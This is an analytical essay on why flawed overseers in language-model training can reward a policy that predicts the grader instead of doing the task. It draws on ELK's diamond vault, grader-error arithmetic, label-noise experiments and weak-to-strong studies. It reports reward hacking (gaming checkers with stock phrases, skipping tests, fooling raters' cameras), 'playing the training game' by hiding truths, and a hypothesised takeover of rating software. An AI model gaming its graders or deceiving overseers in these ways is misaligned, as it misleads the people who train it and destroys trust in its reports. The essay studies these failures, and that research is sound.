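# How overseer errors reward AI models for modeling the overseer instead of the task

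## Feedback, overseers and the two policies a model can learn

Companies that build large language models usually train them in two stages. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text. During post-training, the model produces outputs, an *overseer* judges them, and the training procedure makes outputs like the highly rated ones more likely. The overseer can be a person, an AI system, or a person assisted by an AI system. Its judgments stand in for what the developer wants, such as correct answers or programs that work. The judgments usually match those goals, but when the overseer is wrong, the training procedure still adjusts the model to fit the judgments.

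A model's *policy* is its way of behaving, and very different policies can look the same in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes two well-known cases. A game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level learned to run right. A medical classifier meant to find pneumonia in X-rays learned to recognize which hospital had taken the picture. Both gave the right outputs for the wrong reasons. Similarly, a model that learns from an overseer's judgments may give correct answers because it predicts that the overseer will approve them, and it would give incorrect answers if it predicted that the overseer would approve those.

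### How judgments become behavior

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, break it into three steps. First, the developer samples outputs from the model and collects people's evaluations of them, often as a choice between two conversations. Second, the developer fits a *reward model*, a separate model that learns to predict those evaluations, so it can score outputs no person has seen. Third, the developer tunes the language model to maximize the average of r(x) − p(x) over its outputs x, where r(x) is the reward model's score and p(x) is a penalty, for instance for drifting too far from the starting model. In practice, developers repeat these steps many times.

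That expression does not include the true quality of x. The language model learns from the raters through the reward model, which reproduces their mistakes and adds some of its own.

Where a program can check the output, developers often do without a reward model. In mathematics, the checker compares the final answer with an answer key; in programming, it runs the code against tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes a common version of this training. The model writes a group of responses to one problem, and the checker gives each a 1 or a 0. The procedure then computes each response's *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the checker accepts three of eight responses, the average is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each accepted response gets an advantage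 of about +1.29 and each rejected one about −0.77. Training makes the accepted responses more probable and the rejected ones less probable.

If the checker missed an error in one of the three accepted responses, that response still gets +1.29, the same as each of the two correct ones. Gupta and Joshi note that the procedure amplifies whatever the checker accepts.

### People, programs, and people with help

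People still do a good deal of this judging. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the company engages workers through data-work platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, argue that oversight today ultimately rests on human judgment, even when AI does much of the scoring. They also think people are fast becoming the weakest part of oversight, because each generation of models produces longer and more complex outputs to evaluate.

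An automated overseer, or *grader*, can be a test suite, a reward model or a language model that acts as a judge. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models of that name, describes several kinds. Simple rules and test cases can score tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, DeepSeek replaced the usual reward model, which needs a great many human labels to train, with a language model that evaluates outputs using a rubric. The model being trained is itself the judge, and reinforcement learning improves both its outputs and its judging. DeepSeek describes the resulting scores as highly robust and says the method needs only a small set of human annotations. However, a network that grades its own work may be unusually well placed to predict the grade.

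An *AI-assisted overseer* judges with the help of AI critiques, debates, checks or research. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, people checked the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies. Working alone, they were right 75.1% of the time on average, while an AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time. Accuracy was highest, at 91.3%, when the AI's rating was kept where the AI was confident and the remaining sentences went to people who saw the search results and evidence it had gathered. When the screen also showed the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence, people relied on them too much.

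The overseer that gets the help can itself be an AI. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on the verdicts of a weaker AI judge, which read a critique of each solution before it ruled. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and *reward hacking* means scoring well by exploiting flaws in the reward.)

### Errors with and without a pattern

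All of these overseers make mistakes, and the kind of mistake matters as much as the number. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where the right answer (79.637) is certain and the experimenters can add any kind of error to the grader.

Two flawed graders can start with the same *false approval rate*, the share of wrong outputs that the overseer accepts as right, but differ in whether a model can raise it. Suppose the first accepts each wrong answer with a probability of one in five, whatever the answer looks like. The model can't make a wrong answer more likely to be accepted by changing it. The second accepts any response that contains the word "Certainly", which one in five of the model's wrong answers happen to contain at the start of training. If the model learns to open every response with "Certainly",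 the false approval rate rises to 100%.

The first grader makes *random errors*, which have no pattern, so no policy can anticipate them. The second makes *systematic errors*, which follow a pattern that a model can learn. Egashira and colleagues point out that a random error rate stays constant through training, whereas a systematic one can change as the model learns to trigger or avoid the mistake. One of their graders accepted wrong answers within a fixed relative distance of the right one, and its false approval rate rose to nearly 100% by about the fiftieth training step. An error rate measured before training may therefore be a poor estimate of the rate at the end.

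Real graders have patterns just as odd. Gupta and Joshi report a mathematics checker that accepts an answer off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more, and AI judges that approve a response consisting of a single colon. Wrong rejections can follow a pattern too. A checker that compares strings may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". A model that learns to write fractions in the checker's format has adapted to the overseer without losing accuracy. False approvals are more worrying because they reward wrong answers.

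Random and systematic errors are harder to tell apart when the overseers are people. Casper and colleagues list raters' inattention, lack of time, and temptation to cut corners when they are paid per item. A single lapse is close to random, but a model can cater to a rater's systematic preference for confident prose on every question.

An *exploitable error* is a systematic error that the model can predict while knowing the right answer. If a rater gets careless late in the afternoon, for example, a model with no access to the time of day can't exploit the pattern. Gupta and Joshi use "exploitable" more loosely, for any false approval whose trigger the model produces often enough for training to reinforce it. The stricter definition distinguishes a model that fails at the task because it doesn't know the right answer from one that knows the right answer but has learned that its overseer approves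 a different one, even though the two look alike from outside.

### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the standard illustration. An AI system runs a vault that protects a diamond, and it chooses the actions because the owner does not know how to operate the vault's machinery. Its predictor takes the camera's view and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the system carries out the actions that lead to one of those.

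Some sequences of actions are too complicated for a person to follow. A few of them might end with a fake diamond on the pedestal, or with a camera that still shows the diamond after it is gone. The video would look fine, so people would approve it. But to predict that video correctly, the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere in its calculations, so the system contains the information that the diamond is gone.

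To question the predictor, the owner attaches a *reporter*, an extra output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People answer the same questions about simple cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and a person can tell what happened. Training then pushes the reporter to match their answers.

Two different reporters would pass this training. The *direct translator* puts the predictor's account of what happened into human terms. If the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the direct translator looks up where the diamond is and converts the coordinates into "inside the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The *human simulator* ignores most of that account. It works out what a person would conclude from the actions and the video, and gives that as the answer.

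Their answers to the question about the pedestal compare as follows.

| What happened | What the video shows | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stayed put | A diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber took it | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A robber took it and tampered clumsily with the camera | A diamond, with obvious signs of tampering | No | No | No |
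| A robber took it and tampered without leaving a trace | A diamond | Yes | No | Yes |

In the first three rows the person is right and the reporters give the same answer, so no number of such cases can distinguish them. Their answers differ only in the last row, where the camera has misled the person, which is also the only case where the owner needed the reporter.

Christiano and colleagues mostly assume that the training answers contain no mistakes, and even then they find it troubling that the reporters tie. If a case like the last row gets into the training data with the person's "yes" attached, the reporters no longer tie, because the procedure marks the direct translator wrong and the human simulator right. Christiano and colleagues observe that the human simulator is in a sense the correct way to produce the labels, since a human did produce them, and they discuss such mistakes further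 in an appendix.

The predictor in this example reasons with a tidy network of variables and probabilities, and Christiano and colleagues concede that no trained model will work so neatly. They argue that a training method that fails in an easy, coherent case gives no assurance in a hard one. That seems fair, but it establishes only that a human simulator could pass the training, and leaves open how often real training produces anything like one.

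### The two policies beyond the vault

The direct translator is an example of a *task-following policy*, which aims at the true or intended result regardless of what the overseer will think of it. The human simulator is an example of an *overseer-modeling policy*, which predicts what the overseer will approve and does that. The distinction also applies to tasks other than answering questions. When asked to repair a program, a model with a task-following policy looks for a change that removes the fault, while a model with an overseer-modeling policy looks for a change that will pass the tests. If the tests are thorough, both policies lead to the same change.

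A model can follow the overseer-modeling policy without malice and without having reward as a goal. The human simulator predicts people's opinions from videos. It has no plan to take the diamond or to do anything beyond giving the current answer. Højmark and colleagues use *reward-seeking* to mean the degree to which a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, which they measure by experiment. They leave the motive open, since a model might pursue approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

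A model can even earn reward from an overseer's errors without predicting the overseer. Casper and colleagues describe a robotic hand that researchers tried to teach to grasp an object, using ratings from people who saw only flat images of the scene. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which the raters could not tell apart from reaching for it. It very probably contained no model of the raters. This is a *learned habit*, a fixed behavior that training rewarded. Højmark and colleagues give a programming example, a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped without reasoning about the reward. Habits and overseer-modeling can be indistinguishable during training but lead to different behavior when the overseer changes. If the raters were given a second camera angle, the hand would keep blocking the first until further training corrected it, while a model that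 predicts its raters and has learned of the new camera could change its behavior at once.

To judge a real training process, we first need to know whether the overseer's systematic errors favor the overseer-modeling policy over the task-following one. We also need to know whether a stronger overseer reduces what the overseer-modeling policy can gain or moves that gain to errors that are harder to see. Early results on this second question are mixed. When Kenton and colleagues used the AI judge alone, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell; when a critic assisted the judge, the verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Shi and colleagues compared groups of human raters with and without AI help. Overall accuracy was higher with one form of help (64.5% versus 62.5%), but accuracy on the questions that the AI itself had got wrong was lower (21.8% versus 36.2%). The comparison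 is observational, so the help may not be the whole cause. Still, it shows how an overseer could make fewer mistakes in total but more of the ones that the AI also makes.

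## Calculating when an overseer's mistake pays

One wrong label is enough to break the tie between the vault's two reporters. If the camera misleads people in one of 1,000 training cases, the human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the direct translator matches 999. Christiano and colleagues note that if the person ever makes a mistake, the learning process favors the reporter that copies it.

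They are more careful in an appendix on data errors, where they write that the human simulator can copy any *systematic* error, which excludes slips that nobody could foresee. They also doubt that one mistake would decide the outcome. If a training method favored the direct translator when the labels were perfect, it would still produce the direct translator when a small enough share of the labels were wrong. They call this tolerance a margin of error. A method that needs only 10,000 examples to learn the direct translator can tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000, whereas a developer who wants a billion examples without a single error needs a rate of about one in a billion.

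### From one mistake to a regular one

Human mistakes are rarely that scarce, and many of them repeat. In item 20 of *AGI ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe, Yudkowsky (2022) wrote that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". If a short description such as "prefers confident prose" covers raters' errors on thousands of questions, a model that learns it once can use it on questions that nobody has rated yet. The best predictor of people's ratings therefore includes their errors, so it can predict when a wrong answer will get the higher rating. Yudkowsky regards this as a fact about the raters that holds whatever kind of system learns from them.

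A month later, Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* described a model that could act on such knowledge. In her scenario, a company trains the model on human feedback across many kinds of work, with only basic safety measures. By the end of training, the model understands its graders at least as well as a college student understands how a professor's politics affect grades. If the Catholic Church had trained this model in the 1400s and the model had worked out that the Earth goes around the Sun, it would have earned more reward by hiding the discovery than by reporting it. Cotra calls the resulting policy "playing the training game", in which the model makes its behavior look as good as possible to its graders and knowingly disregards what they intended whenever following their intent would earn less reward.

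Cotra also states that honesty earns as much reward as playing the training game only if training contains no situation in which the model could realize that lying or manipulation would raise its reward. Even then honesty earns no more than playing the training game, so the rewards give no reason to expect it.

Eli Tyre and John Wentworth discussed Yudkowsky's item in a written dialogue, *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (Tyre and Wentworth, 2023). Wentworth's version is the most general of the four. He argues that wherever the ratings differ from the intended goal during training, a model gets more reward by pursuing the ratings. A reader's comment below the dialogue gives an everyday example. When asked how much to spend to save one child from leukemia, most people will say there is no limit, but no health service could act on that answer. A model that knows this about people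 can predict which answer they will rate highly.

Tyre asked whether the problem would go away if the raters knew everything. Wentworth said that it roughly would, although modeling the raters and doing the task would then earn the same reward, and something else, such as simplicity, would settle which one the model learned. Tyre then suggested that perhaps the raters only need to know everything the model knows. Wentworth answered "maybe", because the model might also do harm in ways that neither it nor the raters had thought about. Tyre's second condition is the useful one for calculating when an overseer's error benefits the model. On that view, the model gains from the error only when it knows something the overseer doesn't, so an overseer can be ignorant of a great deal without rewarding lies.

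### The calculation

Both policies get the same mark wherever they give the same answer. Only the cases where the overseer-modeling policy departs from the truth can separate them, and these have two possible results. The policy may match an error and gain a mark that the task-following policy misses, or it may expect an error that never comes and lose a mark that the task-following policy gets. If *g* is the share of all cases with a gain and *l* the share with a loss, then

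advantage = *g* − *l*.

Suppose a model knows the true answer to each of 1,000 questions, and an overseer misjudges 80 of them by rejecting the true answer and accepting a particular false one. The model can predict 60 of these errors. It also wrongly expects an error on 15 questions that the overseer judges correctly.

| Kind of question | Number | Marks for the task-following policy | Marks for the overseer-modeling policy |
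|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer right, model expects it to be right | 905 | 905 | 905 |
| Overseer right, model expects an error | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Overseer wrong, model predicts the error | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Overseer wrong, model does not foresee it | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **920** | **965** |

The advantage is 60/1,000 − 15/1,000 = 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points. A developer who saw only these scores would conclude that the overseer-modeling policy was better. Checking both policies against *held-out truth*, meaning correct answers that the overseer does not see and the reward does not use, would reverse the order. The task-following policy gave 1,000 true answers, while the overseer-modeling policy gave 925 true answers and 75 that it knew were false. The overseer rewarded 60 of the false answers.

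The task-following policy's score also limits the possible advantage. That policy missed 80 marks, so no other policy can beat it by more than 8 points, however well it predicts the overseer. How much of those 8 points a policy can gain depends on how predictable the overseer's errors are. Modeling an overseer that misjudged only 30 questions, all predictably, would gain up to 3 points, while modeling one that misjudged 200 without any pattern would gain nothing.

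### Why random errors pay nobody

Suppose the same overseer still misjudges 8% of the questions, but at random. On each question, a false answer has at most an 8% chance of approval, while the true answer has a 92% chance. If a policy gave false answers to 75 questions, on average 6 would be approved and the other 69 would earn no marks, for an expected score of 857. The policy does best by always answering truthfully, which gives it an expected score of 920, the same as the truthful policy.

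Under Gupta and Joshi's general rule, a right answer outscores a wrong one by an average of *J*, which is 1 minus the false approval rate minus the rate at which the overseer rejects right answers. Here *J* is 1 − 0.08 − 0.08 = 0.84. When *J* is zero, right and wrong answers score the same on average and the rewards carry no information. When *J* is negative, the overseer approves wrong answers more often than right ones, so wrong answers score higher even though the errors are random.

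A model can still learn from an overseer that makes many random errors. In an experiment reported by Gupta and Joshi, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 75.85% when every reward was correct. When they reversed 50%, the model failed to learn. Random errors slow learning and in some set-ups lower the final accuracy, but they create no incentive to follow the overseer's opinion instead of the truth.

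This holds only if the errors stay random. If an annotator makes one mistake in an answer key and training reuses that key many times, the same mistake recurs on every pass, and a model can memorize it. Memorizing it raises the model's score on that question only, so the model is still far from having learned a policy of predicting the overseer.

### Why a well-calibrated policy does not lose on average

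The 15 lost marks in the example suggest that modeling the overseer is a gamble, which might go badly as easily as well. For a policy with realistic estimates it is a gamble with a floor. Call *a* the probability that the overseer approves the true answer to a question, and *b* the probability that it approves the most promising false answer. The task-following policy gives the true answer every time and expects *a*. The overseer-modeling policy gives whichever answer has the better chance, so its expected advantage on that question is

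max(*a*, *b*) − *a*.

This is zero when the true answer has the better chance, and *b* − *a* when the false one does. It is never negative, because the policy can always give the true answer and gives the false one only when that has the better chance.

The argument requires the policy's estimates to be *well calibrated*, meaning that the overseer approves about 80% of the cases where the policy puts the chance of approval at 80%. The policy in the example departed from the truth 75 times and was right about the overseer 60 times, which is 80%. Each departure therefore gained 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of a mark on average, and 75 × 0.6 gives the 45 marks again. Because one departure in five fails, such a policy can still lose marks by departing from the truth on a handful of questions, but over thousands it will almost certainly gain them.

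A policy can be calibrated without knowing much about the overseer. If it knows only that the overseer errs 8% of the time, it would give every false answer at most an 8% chance of being approved, so it would always answer truthfully and tie with a policy that simply tells the truth. In the dialogue, Tyre reached a similar lower bound by thinking about the learning process. He suggested that, with enough training, each reward counts as zero or more evidence for conforming to the rating process, compared with taking the example at face value.

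An overconfident policy has no such protection. If it departed from the truth on 200 questions and only 60 of those departures gained marks, it would lose 140 marks on the rest and finish at 840, well below the task-following policy. Predicting the overseer may also make the model worse at the task. If it caused the model to miss 50 questions it would otherwise have got right, the 45-mark gain would become a 5-mark loss.

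It is hard to say how much extra effort modeling the overseer takes in practice. Christiano and colleagues expect it to take little in the vault, because the predictor already needs a good model of human behavior and the reporter could reuse it. Tyre pointed to human relationships as a case where it seems to take a lot. Working out one's personal advantage in every exchange takes effort, and others can catch it, so caring about one's friends may do about as well. Cotra's statement that honesty can at best tie therefore holds only against a policy that predicts the overseer well and with little effort, since honesty can beat a clumsy one.

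### Does every systematic error pay?

A regular mistake gives the overseer-modeling policy an edge in the way the example shows only if the model can find the right answer where the overseer doesn't, the model can predict the mistake, and the mistake comes up during training. Many systematic errors fail at least one of these conditions, although the four statements of the argument imply that any regular mistake gives the policy an edge.

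**Errors that the model shares.** If the overseer and the model share a false belief, both policies give the same false answer and get the same score. The advantage is then zero, but training on that answer can still do considerable damage. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi report, Zhu and Kang made wrong labels from the model's own wrong answers. Accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when a tenth of the labels were wrong in this way, and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Shared errors may be common when AI systems judge other AI systems. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading AI judges make such similar mistakes that together they are worth about two independent votes. A low advantage can therefore mean either that the overseer is good or that the model makes the same errors.

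**Errors whose pattern the model cannot see or use.** A test suite that misses a certain bug misses it every time, so the error is systematic. But a model that never sees the tests may have no way to exploit the gap. This is a plausible explanation for a result that Gupta and Joshi attribute to Zhang and colleagues, who trained on short programming problems with leaky tests. The leaks inflated the training reward, but accuracy on held-out problems hardly changed, and the number of false approvals did not grow over 800 training steps.

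When an overseer's errors are rare, a model may gain nothing by exploiting them, even if it has noticed a pattern. Suppose 10 questions in 1,000 contain an error the model could exploit, and a warning sign appears on all 10 but also on 20 others. Acting on the sign would gain 10 marks and lose 20, so a calibrated policy would ignore it and give the true answer. Cotra argues that if training contains even a few situations where dishonesty earns a higher score, the best strategy is to watch for them. That is true when a situation the model flags is more likely than not to be one of them, and the rarer they are, the more accurately the model must distinguish them from ordinary ones.

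**Errors that never come up in training.** A reviewer's inability to read a certain programming language gives a model no extra reward if no training task uses that language. This blind spot may still matter a great deal after training, when a customer asks for a program in that language. Cotra's tie depends on ruling out every case where such an error does come up in training. She thinks this would take very clever training methods, extraordinary caution or both, because a capable model would understand things about its graders and its training data that the developers do not.

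**Errors that approve a wrong answer without rejecting the right one.** The formula also shows that a model gains from a false answer only if the true answer would score lower. The grader that accepts any response containing "Certainly" also accepts correct sums, so a model that can do the sum has nothing to gain from a false answer. For a model that knows the answers, the overseer's wrong rejections set the upper limit on the advantage, however many wrong answers the overseer would approve.

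The way the overseer gives its judgment determines whether approving a wrong answer also means rejecting the right one. A rater who compares two responses and picks the false one also rejects the true one. A wrong entry in an answer key likewise marks the wrong answer correct and the correct answer wrong. A test suite scores each program separately, so it can approve both a bad program and a good one. The same lapse of attention can therefore give an honest model's rival a full mark's advantage under a comparison or an answer key, but no advantage under a test suite that passes both programs.

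Strict imitation makes the problem worse. Christiano and colleagues note that if a reporter has to reproduce people's answers exactly, the human simulator can match every arbitrary choice of wording or emphasis, while the direct translator cannot. They suggest penalizing an answer only when it is clearly worse than an alternative. This would not improve people's judgment, but it would reduce the reward for copying their quirks.

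The size of the advantage a model gets from modeling its overseer is a poor guide to how much the training rewards false answers, because some overseer errors reward such modeling without rewarding falsehood. Cai and colleagues, whose figures Gupta and Joshi also report, measured a rule-based mathematics checker that rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no incorrect ones. A model could gain up to 10.4 points by learning which formats the checker accepts, but nothing by giving a wrong answer. Egashira and colleagues built an extreme case, a grader that rejected every answer written in English. One of their Qwen models learned to work in Chinese and kept improving at arithmetic.

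**Errors that reward a model that doesn't know the answer.** A shortcut can also score higher when the model doesn't know the right answer, although the error is then not exploitable. Helff and colleagues trained models on logic puzzles that asked for a general rule, using a checker that tested only whether each example got the right label. According to Gupta and Joshi, the trained models listed the labels one by one instead of finding a rule, and one model did this on up to 74% of the hard puzzles. A correct rule would also have passed, but it is hard to find. If a model's honest attempts succeed 40% of the time and a list of labels always passes, listing the labels raises its pass rate by 60 percentage points.

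The formula covers this case if *a* is the chance that the model's best honest attempt wins approval, taking into account the risk that the attempt fails. Hard tasks lower *a*, which makes shortcuts more rewarding. A model can therefore gain from exploiting an overseer's error on hard questions even if it gains nothing from the same error on easy ones.

A model therefore gains from learning an overseer's systematic error only when the error comes up in training, the model flags it more often when it is present than when it is absent, and the answer the overseer prefers is more likely to be approved than the model's best honest attempt. Many errors meet these conditions, and for those the gain follows from simple arithmetic.

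### A higher score and what may follow from it

The calculation supports only the claim that a policy scores higher. Writers on this subject often infer from this that training will produce that policy, and then that the resulting model will behave badly in new situations, but these are separate claims.

Cotra argues that because training pushes the model to maximize reward, it will push the model to act on what it knows about its graders' mistakes. She considers it dangerous to count on training being powerful enough to produce a world-changing model, yet too weak to push that model away from honesty when honesty predictably earns less reward.

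Yudkowsky, who is at least as pessimistic about the outcome, does not think this step works. In item 16 of his list, he argues that even hard training on an exact target does not make a system pursue that target. His example is evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced people who do not aim to do so. Wentworth accordingly reads item 20 as a conditional claim that if a system ends up optimizing hard for human ratings, the result is disaster. Item 20 leaves open whether training on ratings produces such a system, and taken alone it is compatible with the training working.

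There is some evidence that training can leave a model not copying errors even when copying them would raise its score. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) agrees that systematic errors give models an incentive to fit them, but also notes that when a stronger model learns from a weaker one's labels, it avoids some of the weaker model's errors. The stronger model may have been unable to predict those errors, in which case trying to copy them would not have raised its score. Or it may have missed a higher score it could have earned by copying them, for reasons such as simplicity or the order in which it learned things.

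Even when training does find a policy that scores well because of a faulty reward, the policy may be only a learned habit, like the robotic hand's. In an example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), an agent trained on a boat-racing game learned to circle endlessly and crash into targets for points instead of finishing the race.

The claim about new situations troubled Tyre most. He asked why slightly wrong ratings should lead to catastrophe rather than a small loss of value. Wentworth replied that ratings would be fine if they were only slightly wrong everywhere. He was concerned about situations where ratings are wildly wrong, which a powerful system might reach only after training. For instance, a system that had learned to aim at the ratings themselves might take over the rating software and fill its database with approvals.

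Tyre objected that training would punish anything of that kind. Wentworth answered that a system with an accurate picture of its training would know when it was in a simulation, and would behave there because the real people outside would mark it down for misbehaving. Once it was out of the simulation and could control those people's ratings, the same reasoning would favor seizing control. This answer assumes that the system aims at ratings and reasons about where they come from, which the score advantage cannot establish.

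Cotra concedes that the direct harm during training might be modest, consisting of white lies and answers slanted to suit a grader's politics. She worries about how the strategy behind them would carry over once the model had real power. The 4.5 points in the example measure neither the harm nor this risk, since the formula gives one mark each for a white lie and a false report that the diamond is safe.

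## Judging whether training will find the policy that pays

The 4.5-point advantage in the example is the difference between two finished policies, but training doesn't compare finished policies. A training run starts from one network, samples some of its outputs, adjusts it slightly toward the ones the overseer approved, and ends when the developer stops it. The run may never sample the behavior of a higher-scoring policy, or may end before the network learns it.

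### Learning from mostly wrong labels

In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), a fictional dialogue by Zack M. Davis, an optimist called Simplicia and a pessimist called Doomimir argue about whether human feedback can produce a safe AI. Doomimir says raters' mistakes will push an AI toward modeling the rating process. Simplicia finds this plausible "as philosophy" but can't reconcile it with experiments on image classifiers. A network can learn to read handwritten digits from twenty noisy labels for every correct one, as long as the right label stays slightly more common than the most common wrong one. She therefore asks why biased ratings would cause a catastrophe instead of a small loss of performance. The dialogue breaks off before Doomimir answers.

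In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues kept a fixed set of correctly labeled images and added copies with random labels. With 100 random labels for each correct one, a small network still identified 91% of digits correctly. About 10 of every 100 random labels were correct by chance, so out of every 101 labels, about 11 were correct and about 10 went to each of the nine wrong digits. A larger network that sorted photographs into ten classes reached 85% accuracy with ten random labels for each correct one.

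Simplicia's figure of twenty comes from a second experiment, in which Rolnick and colleagues skewed the noise toward particular wrong digits. They increased the skew in steps until the most common wrong label was as frequent as the right one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under evenly spread noise until the two labels were almost equally frequent.

Wentworth sided with Doomimir in the comments. He pointed out that a classifier learns a probability for every label, but accuracy depends only on its top choice. If people label a fifth of all 1s as 7s, a network shown a 1 will give 7 a probability of about 20% and still answer 1. Accuracy should therefore barely change until the wrong label becomes more common than the right one, then drop sharply. By his reading of the graph, it fell from near 90% to about 50% when the two labels were equally common. Yudkowsky's item 20 concerns cases where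 raters' most common answer is wrong, and Wentworth expects the network to learn the wrong answer in those cases. He also thought the experiment was weak evidence either way.

The reply was that accuracy falls sooner than this account predicts. The right label was the most common one at every level of random noise, so the accuracy curves should have been flat, but they slope downward. The simplest network's accuracy fell to 40% on the digits.

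Rolnick and colleagues attribute most of that slope to a shortage of data. Their network needed 2,000 correctly labeled digits to reach 90% accuracy with ten random labels for each correct one, and 10,000 with fifty. Each training step averages over a batch of examples, in which the random labels roughly cancel out and leave a weaker push toward the right answer. When they simulated an infinitely large batch, accuracy no longer fell as the noise rose. Wentworth's threshold therefore describes training with plentiful data, and a real run can lose accuracy well before the noise reaches that threshold.

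Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved a version of the threshold in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*. If there are *K* possible labels and the errors fall evenly on the wrong ones, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as the data grows, provided the error rate *p* is below (*K* − 1)/*K*. At that limit, the right label's share, 1 − *p*, equals each wrong label's share, *p*/(*K* − 1), so the right label is no longer the most common. The limit is 90% for ten digits and 50% for yes-or-no judgments. The model in Lv and colleagues' experiment with reversed rewards also failed to learn at 50%.

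These results don't conflict with the claim that some errors reward modeling the overseer, because Rolnick and colleagues didn't test noise beyond the point where a wrong label would become more likely than the correct one. Their noise also differed from most human error in that the wrong label could depend on the digit but not on the particular image.

Suppose people misread a fifth of all 1s as 7s, and always the ones with a long top stroke. Across all 1s, the right label is four times as common as 7. But people label every 1 with a long stroke as a 7, and a network that can see the stroke can learn to answer 7 for exactly those. A developer who knows only that raters are right 80% of the time can't tell whether the errors are spread evenly or concentrated in a group like this. The label-noise experiments are reassuring only if the right answer is the most common one within every group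 of cases that the model can recognize.

### When a strong model learns from a weaker one

An overseer that knows less than the model makes clustered errors. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an OpenAI study, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) imitated this situation with language models of different sizes. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and then trained a larger model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained a separate copy of the larger model on correct answers to set a ceiling for the student's performance.

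Their main measure is the share of the gap between teacher and ceiling that the student recovers. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that scores 70% has recovered half the gap, and a student that copied its teacher perfectly would recover none of it.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | More than 20% even across very large gaps in size; often above 50% for the largest students |
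| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers; up to 40% or more when teacher and student are close in size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT replies people prefer | Usually about 10%; almost never above 20% |

Students beat their teachers in nearly every setting, so training on flawed labels does not simply reproduce the flaws. But the result was weakest for predicting people's preferences, which is a reward model's job. On that task, students gained about a tenth of the improvement that correct labels would have given.

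The students also learned some of their teachers' errors. In many cases, a student agreed with its teacher more often than the teacher was right, which can happen only if the two share mistakes. Longer training made this worse when the student was much larger than its teacher. On the preference task, the student's accuracy rose at first, then began to fall before it had finished one pass through the data. Stopping each run when accuracy against the correct answers peaked would have raised the recovered share by about 5 percentage points on preferences and 15 on the language questions. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, plain training on a teacher's labels should lead to perfect imitation of the teacher. A short pilot run may therefore make an overseer look safer than it will be in the full run.

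Model size had the opposite effect. Larger students agreed with their teachers' errors less often than smaller students did, despite having more capacity to learn them. If that trend applied to human overseers, more capable models would copy the overseers' errors less often.

Commenters dispute how much of the students' remaining error came from copying the teacher. Wentworth estimated from the graphs that, in a typical language task, the student was wrong on about 34% of questions, and that for 28 of those 34 percentage points it made the same mistake as the teacher. He attributed all 28 points to learning the teacher's errors. Another commenter objected that a student trained on correct answers would also get many of those questions wrong, because hard questions are hard for both models. The objection seems right, since a teacher and student of equal size make very similar predictions even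 without copying. The 28 points are therefore an upper limit on the error that came from copying.

Burns and colleagues gave their own reason for caution. Their students had never practiced predicting small language models, whereas future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. They therefore tried making the errors easier to imitate, in three ways:

- They trained simple classifiers on a model's internal features and gave the teacher only some of the features that the student had, so the student could reproduce any of the teacher's answers exactly. The student barely improved on its teacher. When random errors replaced the teacher's errors at the same rate, the student did much better than its labels.
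- They kept the share of wrong labels the same but put all the wrong ones on the longest questions. Students learned these errors much faster than they learned a real teacher's.
- They added a sentence to every question giving the teacher's opinion of the answer. The average recovered share fell from about 20% to 0.2%.

The last test is extreme, since the student only had to repeat what it had just read. But a chat user who states an opinion and then rates the reply has also put the overseer's answer in the prompt. Even changing the training objective to reward students for trusting their own predictions hardly helped. That change had raised the recovered share to about 80% on the original language questions, but the share was about 5% when the teacher's opinion was in the prompt.

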